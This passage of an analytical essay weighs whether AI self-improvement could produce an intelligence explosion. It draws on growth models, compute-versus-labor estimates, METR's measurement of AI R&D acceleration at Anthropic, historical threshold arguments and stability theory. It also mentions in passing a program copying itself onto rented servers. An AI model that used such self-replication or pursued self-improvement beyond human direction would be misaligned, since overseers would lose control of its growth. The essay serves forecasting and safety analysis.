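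Ege Erdil and colleagues surveyed methods for making such estimates in 2024. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) summarizes the results as showing that returns to research may be high enough for singular growth, though the evidence is imperfect and varies by field. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, and that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because β can be well above zero and still be smaller than λ.

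A bigger weakness of these estimates is that they measure research effort only by the number of researchers. AI labs also bought much more computing power over the same years and used part of it for experiments. If some of the progress came from those experiments, more researchers alone would have produced less of it, and the estimate of λ is too high.

### Inputs that do not speed up

A process runs no faster than its slowest necessary step allows. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm can be sped up and the rest cannot. If every step takes equally long, the algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. Similarly, if AI can speed up nine hours of a ten-hour task, the task takes 1.9 hours when AI does that part ten times as fast, and still takes one hour when AI does it instantly.

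Thorstad's limit of ten assumes that the share of tasks only people can do stays at a tenth. If AI learns to do nine-tenths of those tasks, the limit becomes 100. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this change. In the model, each 1% rise in the level of technology increases the research that AI can do per unit of computing power by some percentage, and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by another percentage. If that share never shrinks, people remain a bottleneck however cheap AI labor becomes. If it shrinks quickly, the limit rises as AI improves. Thorstad's arithmetic therefore limits how much today's AI can speed up research, but it doesn't limit what later systems could do.

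People are only one possible bottleneck in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists data and the computing power needed to run experiments, run the AI researchers and train the next model. Computing power for experiments has caused the most argument, because millions of AI researchers may be of little use if they all have to wait for the same chips to test their ideas.

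Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether research labor can take the place of computing power. They use a quantity called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. Assume that the supply of chips is fixed and that AI can do all the work of a human researcher. The outcome then depends on σ, as follows (γ is the weight of computing power in research):

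| σ | Computing power and labor | Growth is singular if |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Substitutes | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | In between | (1 − γ) × λ > β |
| Below 1 | Complements | β < 0 |

The first row gives the condition from models that count only researchers. In those models, a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.3 gave an r of 1.2. In the second row, the same values give an r of 0.95 if computing power and labor have equal weight, and growth slows down. The third row requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

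One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It measured how strongly the labs shifted toward computing power as it became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing power, labs used about 2.6% more computing power per researcher. At that value, the two are good substitutes and an explosion is possible.

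In their second version, research depends on the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest model. As the largest models grew, each such experiment needed more computing power, so experiments became more expensive relative to wages even though computing power became cheaper. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers without extra experiments add nothing to progress.

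The data are too weak to decide between these versions. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each lab used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the lab used for training, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". Still, adding the size of the training runs to the calculation changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if the first version were correct.

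Even if σ is below 1, the limit on research effort could be high. Suppose computing power and labor start at one unit each, with equal weight, and only labor grows. If σ is 0.5, infinitely many researchers would only double total research effort. If σ is 0.9, they would multiply it by 512, and a million times as many researchers would multiply it by 88. Growth would not be singular in either case, but with σ at 0.9, AI research could become much faster before computing power held it back.

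### The strength of the loop inside AI companies

The first gains traced to AI-designed improvements were small. In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, reduced the time needed to train a language model by 1%. Naam estimated in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger. By then, AI did a large part of the routine work in the leading labs.

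Naam supports this estimate with OpenAI's records of its models' performance on internal research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. Extrapolating from public benchmarks suggests that the task length for the same success rate would be about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, so real research looks at least ten times harder than benchmark tasks. Similarly, Anthropic reported that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks, but reported no cases of Claude completing one autonomously.

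Naam acknowledges that the two kinds of task are not directly comparable. Benchmark designers pick tasks with clear goals and success criteria, while a researcher's 15-minute task may depend on weeks of background that the model never saw. The gap between the two figures is weak evidence of how fast either is rising. OpenAI's July results are stronger evidence, because they were close to the seven-month average and a strong feedback loop should have produced visible improvement. But seven months is a short time, and a model can speed up research a great deal even if people still have to help it.

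According to Naam, OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold (tokens are the units of text that language models read and write), while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments grow as a power of tokens, the exponent is about 0.1, so doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens.

Tokens are a poor measure of research labor in this comparison, since a model can use them on long chains of reasoning, on routine monitoring or on work that leads nowhere. The number of experiments is also a poor measure of progress, because a better researcher may need fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu mention the possibility that labor could replace computing power through more careful design and selection of experiments. If OpenAI had only enough chips for 1.6 times as many experiments, no amount of AI labor could have raised the number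 further. The figure is evidence that something is limiting the number of experiments, but it doesn't show whether the cause is weak AI researchers or scarce computing power.

### Running many agents at once

An AI lab can copy a trained model as often as its hardware allows, which is why many forecasts of an explosion include millions of AI researchers. In a follow-up post, Naam argues that adding agents makes work faster but does much less to make harder problems solvable. Naam ranks returns by how quickly they fall:

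- With linear returns, twice the input brings twice the output.
- With a power law, output grows as the input raised to a power below 1. At a power of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input, and at 0.2 it takes 32 times.
- With logarithmic returns, each multiplication of the input brings the same fixed gain, such as five more points for every tenfold increase.
- With anything weaker, even successive tenfold increases bring smaller and smaller gains.

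Naam finds that the clearest experiments with larger teams of agents point to logarithmic returns or worse. Models that predict an explosion assume much higher returns. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues (2026) assume that doubling effective research labor makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. This corresponds to a λ, the exponent on research labor, of about 1.4, whereas Jones's model doesn't allow a λ above 1.

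If returns to extra agents are logarithmic, the loop would eventually slow down. Suppose the number of agents N rises in proportion to software efficiency, their combined output is log(N), and β is 0.2. The percentage growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to log(N)/N^0.2, which rises until there are about 148 agents and falls after that. At a lab that already runs thousands of agents, the growth rate would fall from the start.

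But the type of return depends on the scale used to measure capability, just as it did for chess. If a team of agents gained five points on Epoch AI's capability index for every tenfold increase in computing power, Naam would call the returns logarithmic. According to a rule of thumb from Epoch, a research group, which Naam uses elsewhere, five points correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Measured by time horizon, the same team's returns follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. Neither description shows how much faster the team would improve AI software, which the loop depends on. An experiment that gave teams of different sizes the same training budget and compared the improvements they found would come closer to answering the question.

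OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem shows what agents can do together. The problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. About 10,000 agents worked on it concurrently for 88 hours, or roughly a century of agent time. Naam replies that the number of agents measures how much labor OpenAI used, not how much each agent contributed. That is fair, since nobody has published what a hundred agents would have managed in the same time. For self-improvement, though, doing a century of work in four days is valuable even if no agent becomes more intelligent, because it shortens the time between generations of AI.

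### Measurements of acceleration

Naam argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, but there was already some evidence that it had. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique can speed up progress for a while without AI accelerating AI research, so this evidence does not show that AI is improving itself.

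METR's study of Anthropic examined causes in more depth. METR staff worked with the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and held about fifteen interviews. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

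Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices of method gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to METR, this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

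METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Employees' estimates were much higher, with some informal polls suggesting that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. Bottlenecks could explain the difference. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast.

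METR points out weaknesses in the estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers, so outsiders can't check it.

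Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* recounts another objection from skeptics, that Anthropic's progress seemed to come from spending on computing power, which was growing even faster. This doesn't quite contradict METR, because if the growth in computing power did not speed up, it can drive most of the progress without explaining why progress sped up. But METR's confident statement covers training compute, and a lab might also speed up by spending more on experiments or on running its AI assistants.

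Progress can speed up even when returns are diminishing. If λ is 0.3, ten times as much research effort makes progress only twice as fast. Anthropic could have doubled its pace by using far more AI labor, with each additional unit achieving less than the one before. Garicano and Imas similarly describe an industry in which progress has accelerated while each advance has taken more resources. The loop can sustain itself only if the improvements also supply enough new research labor to meet that growing requirement, and we can't infer from a 1.9-times speed-up whether they do.

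METR also looked for signs of a slowdown. In passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it reported no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It added that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study and that it was not confident in the current one. This is some evidence against Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, in which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, but it isn't strong because Anthropic's computing power was growing too.

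thezvi reads the report as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away if the trend continues. The data fit very different futures, however. Suppose AI could do half of all research instantly and could never help with the other half. Progress would become twice as fast and then stay at that speed forever. The early part of a singular curve could also show a doubling over one year. Measurements from that year alone would not separate the two, because the difference lies in what happens to the other half of the work later on.

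A longer series would help only partly, because whether growth is singular also depends on what happens at levels of capability that no one has reached. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests watching how returns change as systems improve, and how far labs can shorten each round of improvement. Ord proposes that governments could require the leading labs to report how long each round takes, since growth cannot be singular once the rounds stop getting shorter.

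### Mathematics and research that is harder to check

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel treats AI's recent results in mathematics as a preview of what will happen in AI research. In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is best at, where great persistence uncovers a lot of "low-hanging fruit".

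If this is correct, AI research could speed up abruptly, as mathematics did, but the easy improvements would run out. A field may contain thousands of improvements that people missed because nobody had the patience to look for them, and AI could find most of them in a short time. Progress after that would depend on whether these improvements make AI better at finding the rest. The results in mathematics aren't evidence about this, because solving the Navier–Stokes problem did not make AI better at mathematics.

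Mathematics also has an unusual advantage because a computer can check a proof. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that systems improve themselves most where the check on their work is strongest. They rank formal proof checkers as the strongest check and a model's unaided judgment of its own answers as the weakest. Models that revise their reasoning without outside feedback often fail to improve it and sometimes make it worse. The survey also found that people still choose the direction of research, partly because there is no test for whether a question is worth asking.

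AI can also produce training data more easily in some fields than in others. As Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains, AI can write endless mathematics problems, keep the ones whose answers prove correct and train on them. In other fields it has less usable data and would have to learn from far fewer examples than current systems need.

AI research falls somewhere between these cases. A program can check much of the work automatically by measuring whether a change makes training faster or raises a benchmark score. But while a computer can usually verify a proof cheaply, researchers may need a large, very expensive training run to find out whether some ideas about training large models work. If small experiments predict the results of large ones well, researchers can test these ideas almost as freely as proofs, and Patel's comparison holds. If they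 predict them badly, the number of large experiments researchers can run will limit progress, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate.

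## Earlier arguments for a threshold near human intelligence

Long before anyone could measure whether AI was speeding up AI research, several writers argued from general principles that something changes at or near the human level of intelligence. They made two opposite claims, both using the word "threshold". One is that machines must pass a threshold near human level before their improvements to machines become self-sustaining instead of dying out. The other is that there is a ceiling near human level. Both claims could be true. If the self-sustaining threshold is below the ceiling, an explosion can start and then stop at the ceiling. If the threshold is above the ceiling, no explosion can start.

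### Turing's atomic pile

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) compared minds with an atomic pile, the early name for a nuclear reactor. He was answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On that view, a machine given an idea responds and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. A neutron entering a pile below its critical size likewise causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

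Turing thought that most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought that a small proportion were supercritical and could turn one idea into a whole theory, while animal minds were clearly subcritical. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical but didn't argue that it could, and he called the passage a recitation "tending to produce belief". Although his comparison concerns ideas that lead to more ideas within one mind, not machines that design better machines, it places the critical point within the human range.

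The arithmetic is the same for self-improvement. The reproduction factor, k, is the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. The table starts with 1,000 improvements made by people and assumes that k never changes.

| k | New improvements in round 50 | Total after 50 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 9,954 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 51,000 | No limit |
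| 1.1 | 117,391 | 1.28 million | No limit |

If k is 0.9, the loop eventually multiplies the original human contribution by ten. Naam estimates that today's loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger. If strength means k, his estimate puts k between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI would add only 11% to 25% to what people achieved by themselves.

The table's weakness is that it holds k fixed. If improvements get harder to find, k could start at 1.1 and later fall below 1, and the process would die out. The table also counts rounds rather than time, which matters greatly in a reactor. Yudkowsky explains that about 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have faded. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the pile its k of 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second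 instead of every two minutes. Doubling takes about 1,160 rounds in both cases, but the average round was more than a thousand times longer in the actual pile.

Yudkowsky applies this to AI, where rewriting software or renting more computers takes far less time than building a new chip factory.

### Von Neumann's level of complication

John von Neumann proposed another threshold in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Arthur Burks edited for the posthumous *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Von Neumann observed that living things descend from much simpler ones, yet a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A machine that builds another seems to need both a complete description of it and the equipment to build it, so each generation should be simpler than the last. He called this tendency degenerative.

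His solution was a machine with three components. A builds whatever a description specifies, B copies descriptions, and C controls the other two. The machine carries a description of A, B and C together, and it reproduces in three steps:

1. C makes B copy the description.
2. C makes A build a new A, B and C from one of the copies.
3. C attaches the remaining copy to the new machine and releases it.

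The offspring is as complicated as its parent. If the description includes an extra device D, the offspring will have D, and a random change in the description of D will pass to later generations. Some of those changes could make the descendants more complicated than their ancestors. Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* stresses that this increase in complexity was von Neumann's real aim. He thought copying by itself was trivial, since crystals do it without becoming more complex.

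Von Neumann concluded that there is a minimum number of parts below which machines can make only simpler machines. Above that minimum, they can make equally or more complicated ones, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions but admitted that he had no good estimate. He added that the number depends on what counts as a part, and warned that counting whole organisms as parts would assume what needs to be explained.

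That warning applies to AI. A program that copies itself onto rented servers needs very little complexity to reproduce, because its "parts" include finished chips, power stations and operating systems. A machine that had to make its own chips from raw materials would need vastly more. Von Neumann's construction refutes the principle that nothing can build something more complicated than itself. But all the novelty in it comes from random changes, as in evolution, so it gives no reason to expect rapid growth in intelligence. It also doesn't address the opposite danger, that large systems become unstable or accumulate copying errors.

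### Whether the critical point is at human level

Walsh accepts that some level of intelligence may be a tipping point but sees no reason why it should be the human level. Human intelligence is a range, and descriptions of the singularity rarely specify whether a machine must pass the average person or the most intelligent one who ever lived. Walsh also doubts that the human level is special because Copernicus and Darwin both showed that people are less special than they had thought. A defender might answer that only people can design intelligence. Walsh replies that this assumes the conclusion, because people may not be intelligent enough to build the machine that would start the singularity.

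The best reply is to drop the claim that human-level intelligence is special. AI researchers happen to be human, so human ability is a convenient measure of what AI research takes. Yudkowsky thinks an explosion needs much less than Good's starting point, a machine far better than any person at everything. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any foresight, although it may have taken between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms. An AI could be a worse computer scientist than a person and still succeed by trying many more ideas and using each improvement in its next search.

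Yudkowsky then puts rough bounds on the threshold. It must be above the level of an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, because running one on itself does not set off an explosion. It is probably below the level of an AI that matches von Neumann at computer science but works faster and runs in many copies. If that AI could not build something better than itself, people could not build it either. His median guess is somewhere in between, and he says it rests mostly on ignorance.

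A fast von Neumann might well build one better machine, but the improvements also have to continue, and the next step may be harder, which weakens the case for the upper bound. The threshold can also move. Yudkowsky points out that more hardware and better algorithms each make the other more valuable, so a system doesn't become critical at a fixed amount of computing power. By the same reasoning, AI could surpass human researchers and remain below the threshold if the easy discoveries had run out by then.

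Yudkowsky also expected little middle ground between a self-improving mind that gets stuck without outside help and one that breaks through into a fast explosion. He wrote that the border between them "need not be wide". AI in 2026 seems to fall between the two. It does much of the routine work of AI research and has probably sped up progress considerably, but people still direct it. Yudkowsky was describing machines that work without help, so this does not refute him, but it shows that AI can contribute a great deal to the research before it can do it alone.

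### The evolutionary argument for a ceiling

The argument for a ceiling near human level also starts from evolution. Intelligence let people dominate the planet, so natural selection should have kept increasing it until further gains brought no net benefit. If human brains are now at that point, the returns to intelligence might fall steeply just above human level.

Further gains can stop being worthwhile because the benefits shrink or because the drawbacks are large. Suppose that a brain of size B adds 10√B to an animal's fitness and that each unit of size subtracts 1. The best size is 25. If each unit subtracts half as much, the best size is 100, and if it subtracts a tenth as much, the best size is 2,500. The benefits diminish along the same curve in all three cases. The size at which evolution stopped is therefore a guide to machines only if machines face similar drawbacks.

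The argument also assumes that evolution had time to finish increasing human intelligence. By Yudkowsky's figures, a mutation that raises an individual's reproductive success by 3% has a 6% chance of spreading through a population. In a population of 500,000, this takes about 875 generations, or more than 20,000 years. Natural selection favors traits that lead to more offspring, and the ability to make discoveries may not. Von Neumann, whom many colleagues considered the most intelligent person alive, had one child, and an inventor's neighbors can copy an invention without the biological burden of a larger brain.

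Energy is the most obvious constraint on brain size. The brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. In *Evolution of the human brain*, Hofman argues that the heart and blood vessels could evolve to feed and cool a much larger brain, and cites an estimate that heat and energy alone would not limit it until it was at least ten times its present size. But our ancestors also had to find the food, so a larger brain may have needed more than it was worth long before the body became unable to support it. The owner of an AI system can buy more electricity, and a data center uses far more than the brain's 15 watts.

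The second drawback of a larger brain, which computers don't share, is a more difficult birth. According to the "obstetrical dilemma", walking upright favored a compact pelvis while larger brains needed a wider birth canal. *Take it to the limit* reports that a human newborn's brain is only 28% of the size of its mother's, against an average of 43% in other primates, but that researchers still disagree about whether the pelvis or the mother's energy supply is responsible. The birth canal does not seem to be a fixed barrier. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, measured the fit between head and pelvis in a wide range of primates. Humans had the tightest fit of any living ape, but squirrel monkeys and bushbabies had tighter ones. Much of the human brain's growth also happens after birth, and Neanderthals may have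 had larger brains than ours.

### Wiring and trade-offs

Hofman considers wiring a more serious limit than energy or birth. If every unit in a network connects to every other, 10 units need 90 connections and 100 units need 9,900. Brains avoid this by connecting each unit to only some of the others, but wiring still takes up a larger share of the space in larger brains. White matter, which consists mostly of long-distance fibers, fills 6% of the neocortex in hedgehogs and more than 40% in humans. Longer fibers also delay signals, and thicker fibers, which carry signals faster, take up more room.

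In Hofman's model, the brain's processing capacity peaks at a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimeters, two to three times the present size. Another model he cites puts the peak at about twice the present size, with today's brain 20% to 30% below the best possible performance. So even the strongest biological candidate for a ceiling is somewhat above human level. Both estimates are for a brain with the same basic design, whereas Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from better algorithms, not size.

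Wiring delays also limit computers, but at a much larger physical scale. The brain's fastest fibers take 1 to 5 milliseconds to carry a signal across the cortex. In that time, light in an optical cable travels 200 to 1,000 kilometers.

Improving one mental ability can also harm another. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii whose memory seemed to have no limit, but who had trouble remembering faces because every change of expression made them look different to him. Attention involves a similar trade-off, because people need to persist long enough to finish a task but not so long that they miss better options. Drugs that strengthen focus can therefore help people who have too little of it, but do nothing for others or even impair their performance. Randall and colleagues found in 2005 that the stimulant modafinil improved performance only among people with lower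 IQs.

A person has to use one brain for both exact memory and generalization, but an AI system can use a separate program for each. The choice between persisting and switching is harder to avoid, because anything with limited time has to make it. But the existence of a best level of persistence doesn't cap intelligence. A faster or better-informed system will still do better when each system strikes its own best balance.

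Another argument for a ceiling is that any mind at human level can already think anything thinkable, so only speed is left to gain. Greg Egan imagines a theorem to this effect in his novel *Schild's Ladder*. The idea resembles the fact that one general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Yudkowsky replies that an immortal person who could not understand linear algebra could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand on an endless paper tape, following every step, and still not understand linear algebra.

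### Human evolution as evidence about returns

Yudkowsky reads the same evolutionary history as evidence against steeply falling returns. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, evolution should have slowed down. Instead, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took about 1.8 million years, less than the 3.2 million from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The whole process also didn't require a hundredfold increase in brain size, since human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees'.

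The growth of the brain is evidence that extra thinking was still worth the energy it used. If early humans had been near the point where more thinking was useless, their brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, doing the same work for less energy, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough spends less on lighting when light bulbs become more efficient.

Yudkowsky then asks what would happen if the mind did its own improving. Suppose that intelligence is E^a, where E is all the effort spent on improvement so far, and that effort is added at a rate equal to intelligence. The result depends on a:

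- If a is 0.5, intelligence grows linearly.
- If a is 1, it grows exponentially.
- If a is 1.2, it becomes infinite in a finite time.

He judges that the fossil record looks linear or moderately better than linear, which would put a at 1 or somewhat above.

The record is not detailed enough to support this distinction. Competition among early humans probably depended increasingly on brains, so selection may have grown stronger and hidden a fall in returns. Yudkowsky accepts the first part but doubts that the fall could have been large, because mutations with tiny benefits rarely spread. However, the benefit that matters for this argument is additional offspring. If people preferred the most intelligent mates, as he concedes they may have, a very small gain in intelligence could have led to many more children.

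Much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from language, a change that let knowledge accumulate across generations and cannot happen twice. There is also a selection effect, since no one exists to notice on planets where intelligence was too hard to evolve. Evolutionary history is fairly good evidence that returns did not collapse on the way to human-level intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence about returns above that level, where it contains no examples.

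### Machines that outperform experts

By late 2026, chess programs had been far stronger than any person for years, and OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which generations of mathematicians had failed to solve. Human level is therefore not a ceiling in chess or in at least some of mathematics. This also weakens the broader evolutionary argument. If a limit on intelligence itself, rather than on what a body can support, had kept human brains from becoming more intelligent, machines should not have passed them in such demanding fields.

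The ceiling could still be only slightly above human level, since solving the Navier–Stokes problem took thousands of agents working together. Alternatively, it could apply only in fields where answers are hard to check.

These successes are also weak evidence about the self-sustaining threshold. In 2013, Yudkowsky described an AI that could predict protein structures only after a rapid series of self-improvements. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem in 2020 without improving itself. The threshold depends on how much a system contributes to AI research, which can be nothing even if the system is far better than experts in another field.

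## Whether complex systems break down as they grow

Machines have passed human experts in several fields without breaking down, but at some higher level they might still collapse and lose capability that they already had. The argument that this will happen runs as follows:

1. More intelligence requires more complexity.
2. Beyond some level, more complexity makes a system unstable.
3. AI that keeps becoming more intelligent will therefore eventually break down.

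Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if AI reaches that level of complexity, its designers find no way to raise the level, and the instability destroys capability instead of merely changing how the system behaves.

### Whether intelligence requires complexity

The economist Robin Hanson compared minds to cities, which also have many parts that depend on one another. He argued that both improve best in small steps because nobody knows enough to redesign the whole. *The greater a technology’s complexity, the more slowly it improves?*, a forum post that quotes Hanson, also reports a study by researchers at MIT and elsewhere who mapped the connections between the components of technologies and found that the more complex ones improved more slowly. This is evidence of diminishing returns, but it doesn't suggest that complex technologies eventually stop working.

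A system can become more intelligent without a more complicated design. Developers can make a language model more capable by training a larger version of the same design, which has more parts but few new kinds of part. They can also run more copies of the model, which leaves each copy as simple as before, although a team of thousands of agents is more complex than one agent. Some improvements simplify a system, such as replacing several pieces of code that do the same job with a single piece.

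It is plausible that complex systems, especially teams, tend to break down as they grow, but nobody knows how much complexity a given gain in intelligence requires. If AI could become a thousand times as capable while its complexity only doubled, a real limit on complexity might never matter.

### May's criterion

Ecologists used to expect complex ecosystems to be more stable, because if one species disappeared, the others would have more ways to adjust. In 1972 Robert May challenged this with a mathematical model that *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes as "something of a polemic".

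May's model has S parts, which could be species, in an equilibrium where nothing changes. After a small disturbance, each part by itself would return to equilibrium at a rate that the model sets to 1. But each part also affects each other part with probability C. The strength of each effect is a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Small disturbances then follow this equation:

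dx/dt = (B − I)x

Here x lists how far each part is from equilibrium, B contains the random effects, and −I represents each part's own tendency to return. The eigenvalues of B − I determine whether the basic patterns of disturbance grow or shrink, and the system is stable only if all of them have negative real parts. As Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, explains, the eigenvalues of B lie approximately in a disk of radius σ√(SC). Subtracting I moves the disk one unit in the negative direction, so a large random system is almost certain to be stable only if:

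σ√(SC) < 1

The square root appears because random effects partly cancel. Each part receives about SC of them, and their combined size grows only as the square root of their number.

Suppose C is 0.1 and σ is 0.3. With 100 parts, the left side is 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95, so the system is stable. Doubling the number of parts to 200 raises the left side to 0.3 × √20, or about 1.34, which makes the system unstable. The boundary is at about 111 parts.

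In May's criterion, size affects stability only through the number of connections per part, SC. In the example, a system of 100 parts has about 10 connections per part. If designers kept that number at 10, the left side would stay at 0.95 even with a million parts. They could also let each part gain connections but make each connection weaker. Engineers do something similar in neural networks, where they usually give connections smaller random starting strengths when each unit has more inputs. May's criterion therefore supports the second premise only for systems whose parts keep gaining connections that do not get weaker.

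A system that is unstable in May's sense also doesn't necessarily collapse. The criterion covers small disturbances near one equilibrium, and a system that leaves that equilibrium may settle into another. *Modeling biological networks* (2021) describes how modelers use this to construct stable ecosystems. They start with a large pool of species and let the system change until a smaller, stable set remains.

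### Systems that are not random

Nobody builds an AI system by connecting parts at random. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) attributes the lasting influence of May's result to its implication that large ecosystems, since they exist, must have structural features that random systems lack.

One such feature is that the two parts in a pair affect each other in opposite ways, as when a predator benefits from its prey but harms it. If ρ is the correlation between the two effects in each pair, the condition becomes σ√(SC) × (1 + ρ) < 1. With a ρ of −0.5, the example system of 200 parts scores 0.67 instead of 1.34, and it would stay stable up to about 444 parts. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2012) proved that predator-prey networks can be stable at any size if the paired effects are closely enough linked. Mutual benefit and competition make a network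 less stable. A team of AI agents that only reinforce one another's conclusions may therefore be more fragile than one in which some agents correct others.

*No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* (Jacquet, Moritz et al., 2016) tested May's prediction that more complex systems are less stable, using models of 116 real food webs. It found no link between stability and the number of species, the share of possible connections or the spread of interaction strengths. The researchers then shuffled the data to remove one natural feature at a time. Real food webs have many weak interactions and a few strong ones. When the researchers replaced this pattern with a normal distribution, stability fell as complexity rose, as May had predicted.

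This does not show that complexity is harmless. Ecologists can only study food webs that have survived, which leaves out any that grew complex and failed. The webs also had only 6 to 54 species. Allesina and Tang found that, in theory, many weak interactions make large predator-prey networks less likely to be stable, and Jacquet and colleagues suspect that the small size of real webs explains why their results differ. Still, AI goes through the same kind of selection, since developers keep the versions that work and discard the rest.

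May's criterion also assumes that all parts of a system respond equally fast to a disturbance. *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* (2018) calls this highly unlikely in any complex system and attributes the stability of some very complex systems to differences in response rates.

Dividing a system into modules often does little to stabilize it. Suppose the 200 parts form two separate blocks of 100 but keep the same total number of connections. The probability of a connection within each block then rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the score for each block is 0.3 × √20, the same as before. Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016), in *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*, found that modules had a moderate stabilizing effect when there were two blocks of similar size and the average interaction was negative. In most other cases, modules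 made no difference or made the system less stable. In May's model, modular design reliably helps if it reduces the number or strength of connections, as engineers usually intend.

### Societies that become too costly

In *Social complexity and sustainability* (2006), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argues that societies respond to problems by adding specialists, institutions, rules and technology. These additions usually work, but they all need upkeep. Societies first adopt the solutions that require the fewest resources, so each further addition tends to bring less benefit for the resources it uses. Between 1850 and 1910, for example, American dairy farmers raised the yield per cow by 50% through better feeding, winter milking and improved sanitation, but output per unit of labor fell by 17.5%. If returns keep falling, a society becomes vulnerable to collapse, which Tainter defines as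 the rapid loss of an established level of complexity.

Diminishing returns alone do not cause collapse. The city in Sandberg's upkeep equation stopped growing at size 4, where upkeep used all its output. If a bad harvest permanently reduced its output by 10%, the city would shrink gradually to size 3.24 and stay there. A sudden collapse requires something else, such as parts that cannot shrink without disabling others. In Tainter's theory, a society loses the reserves it would need in a crisis, which makes such a chain of failures more likely.

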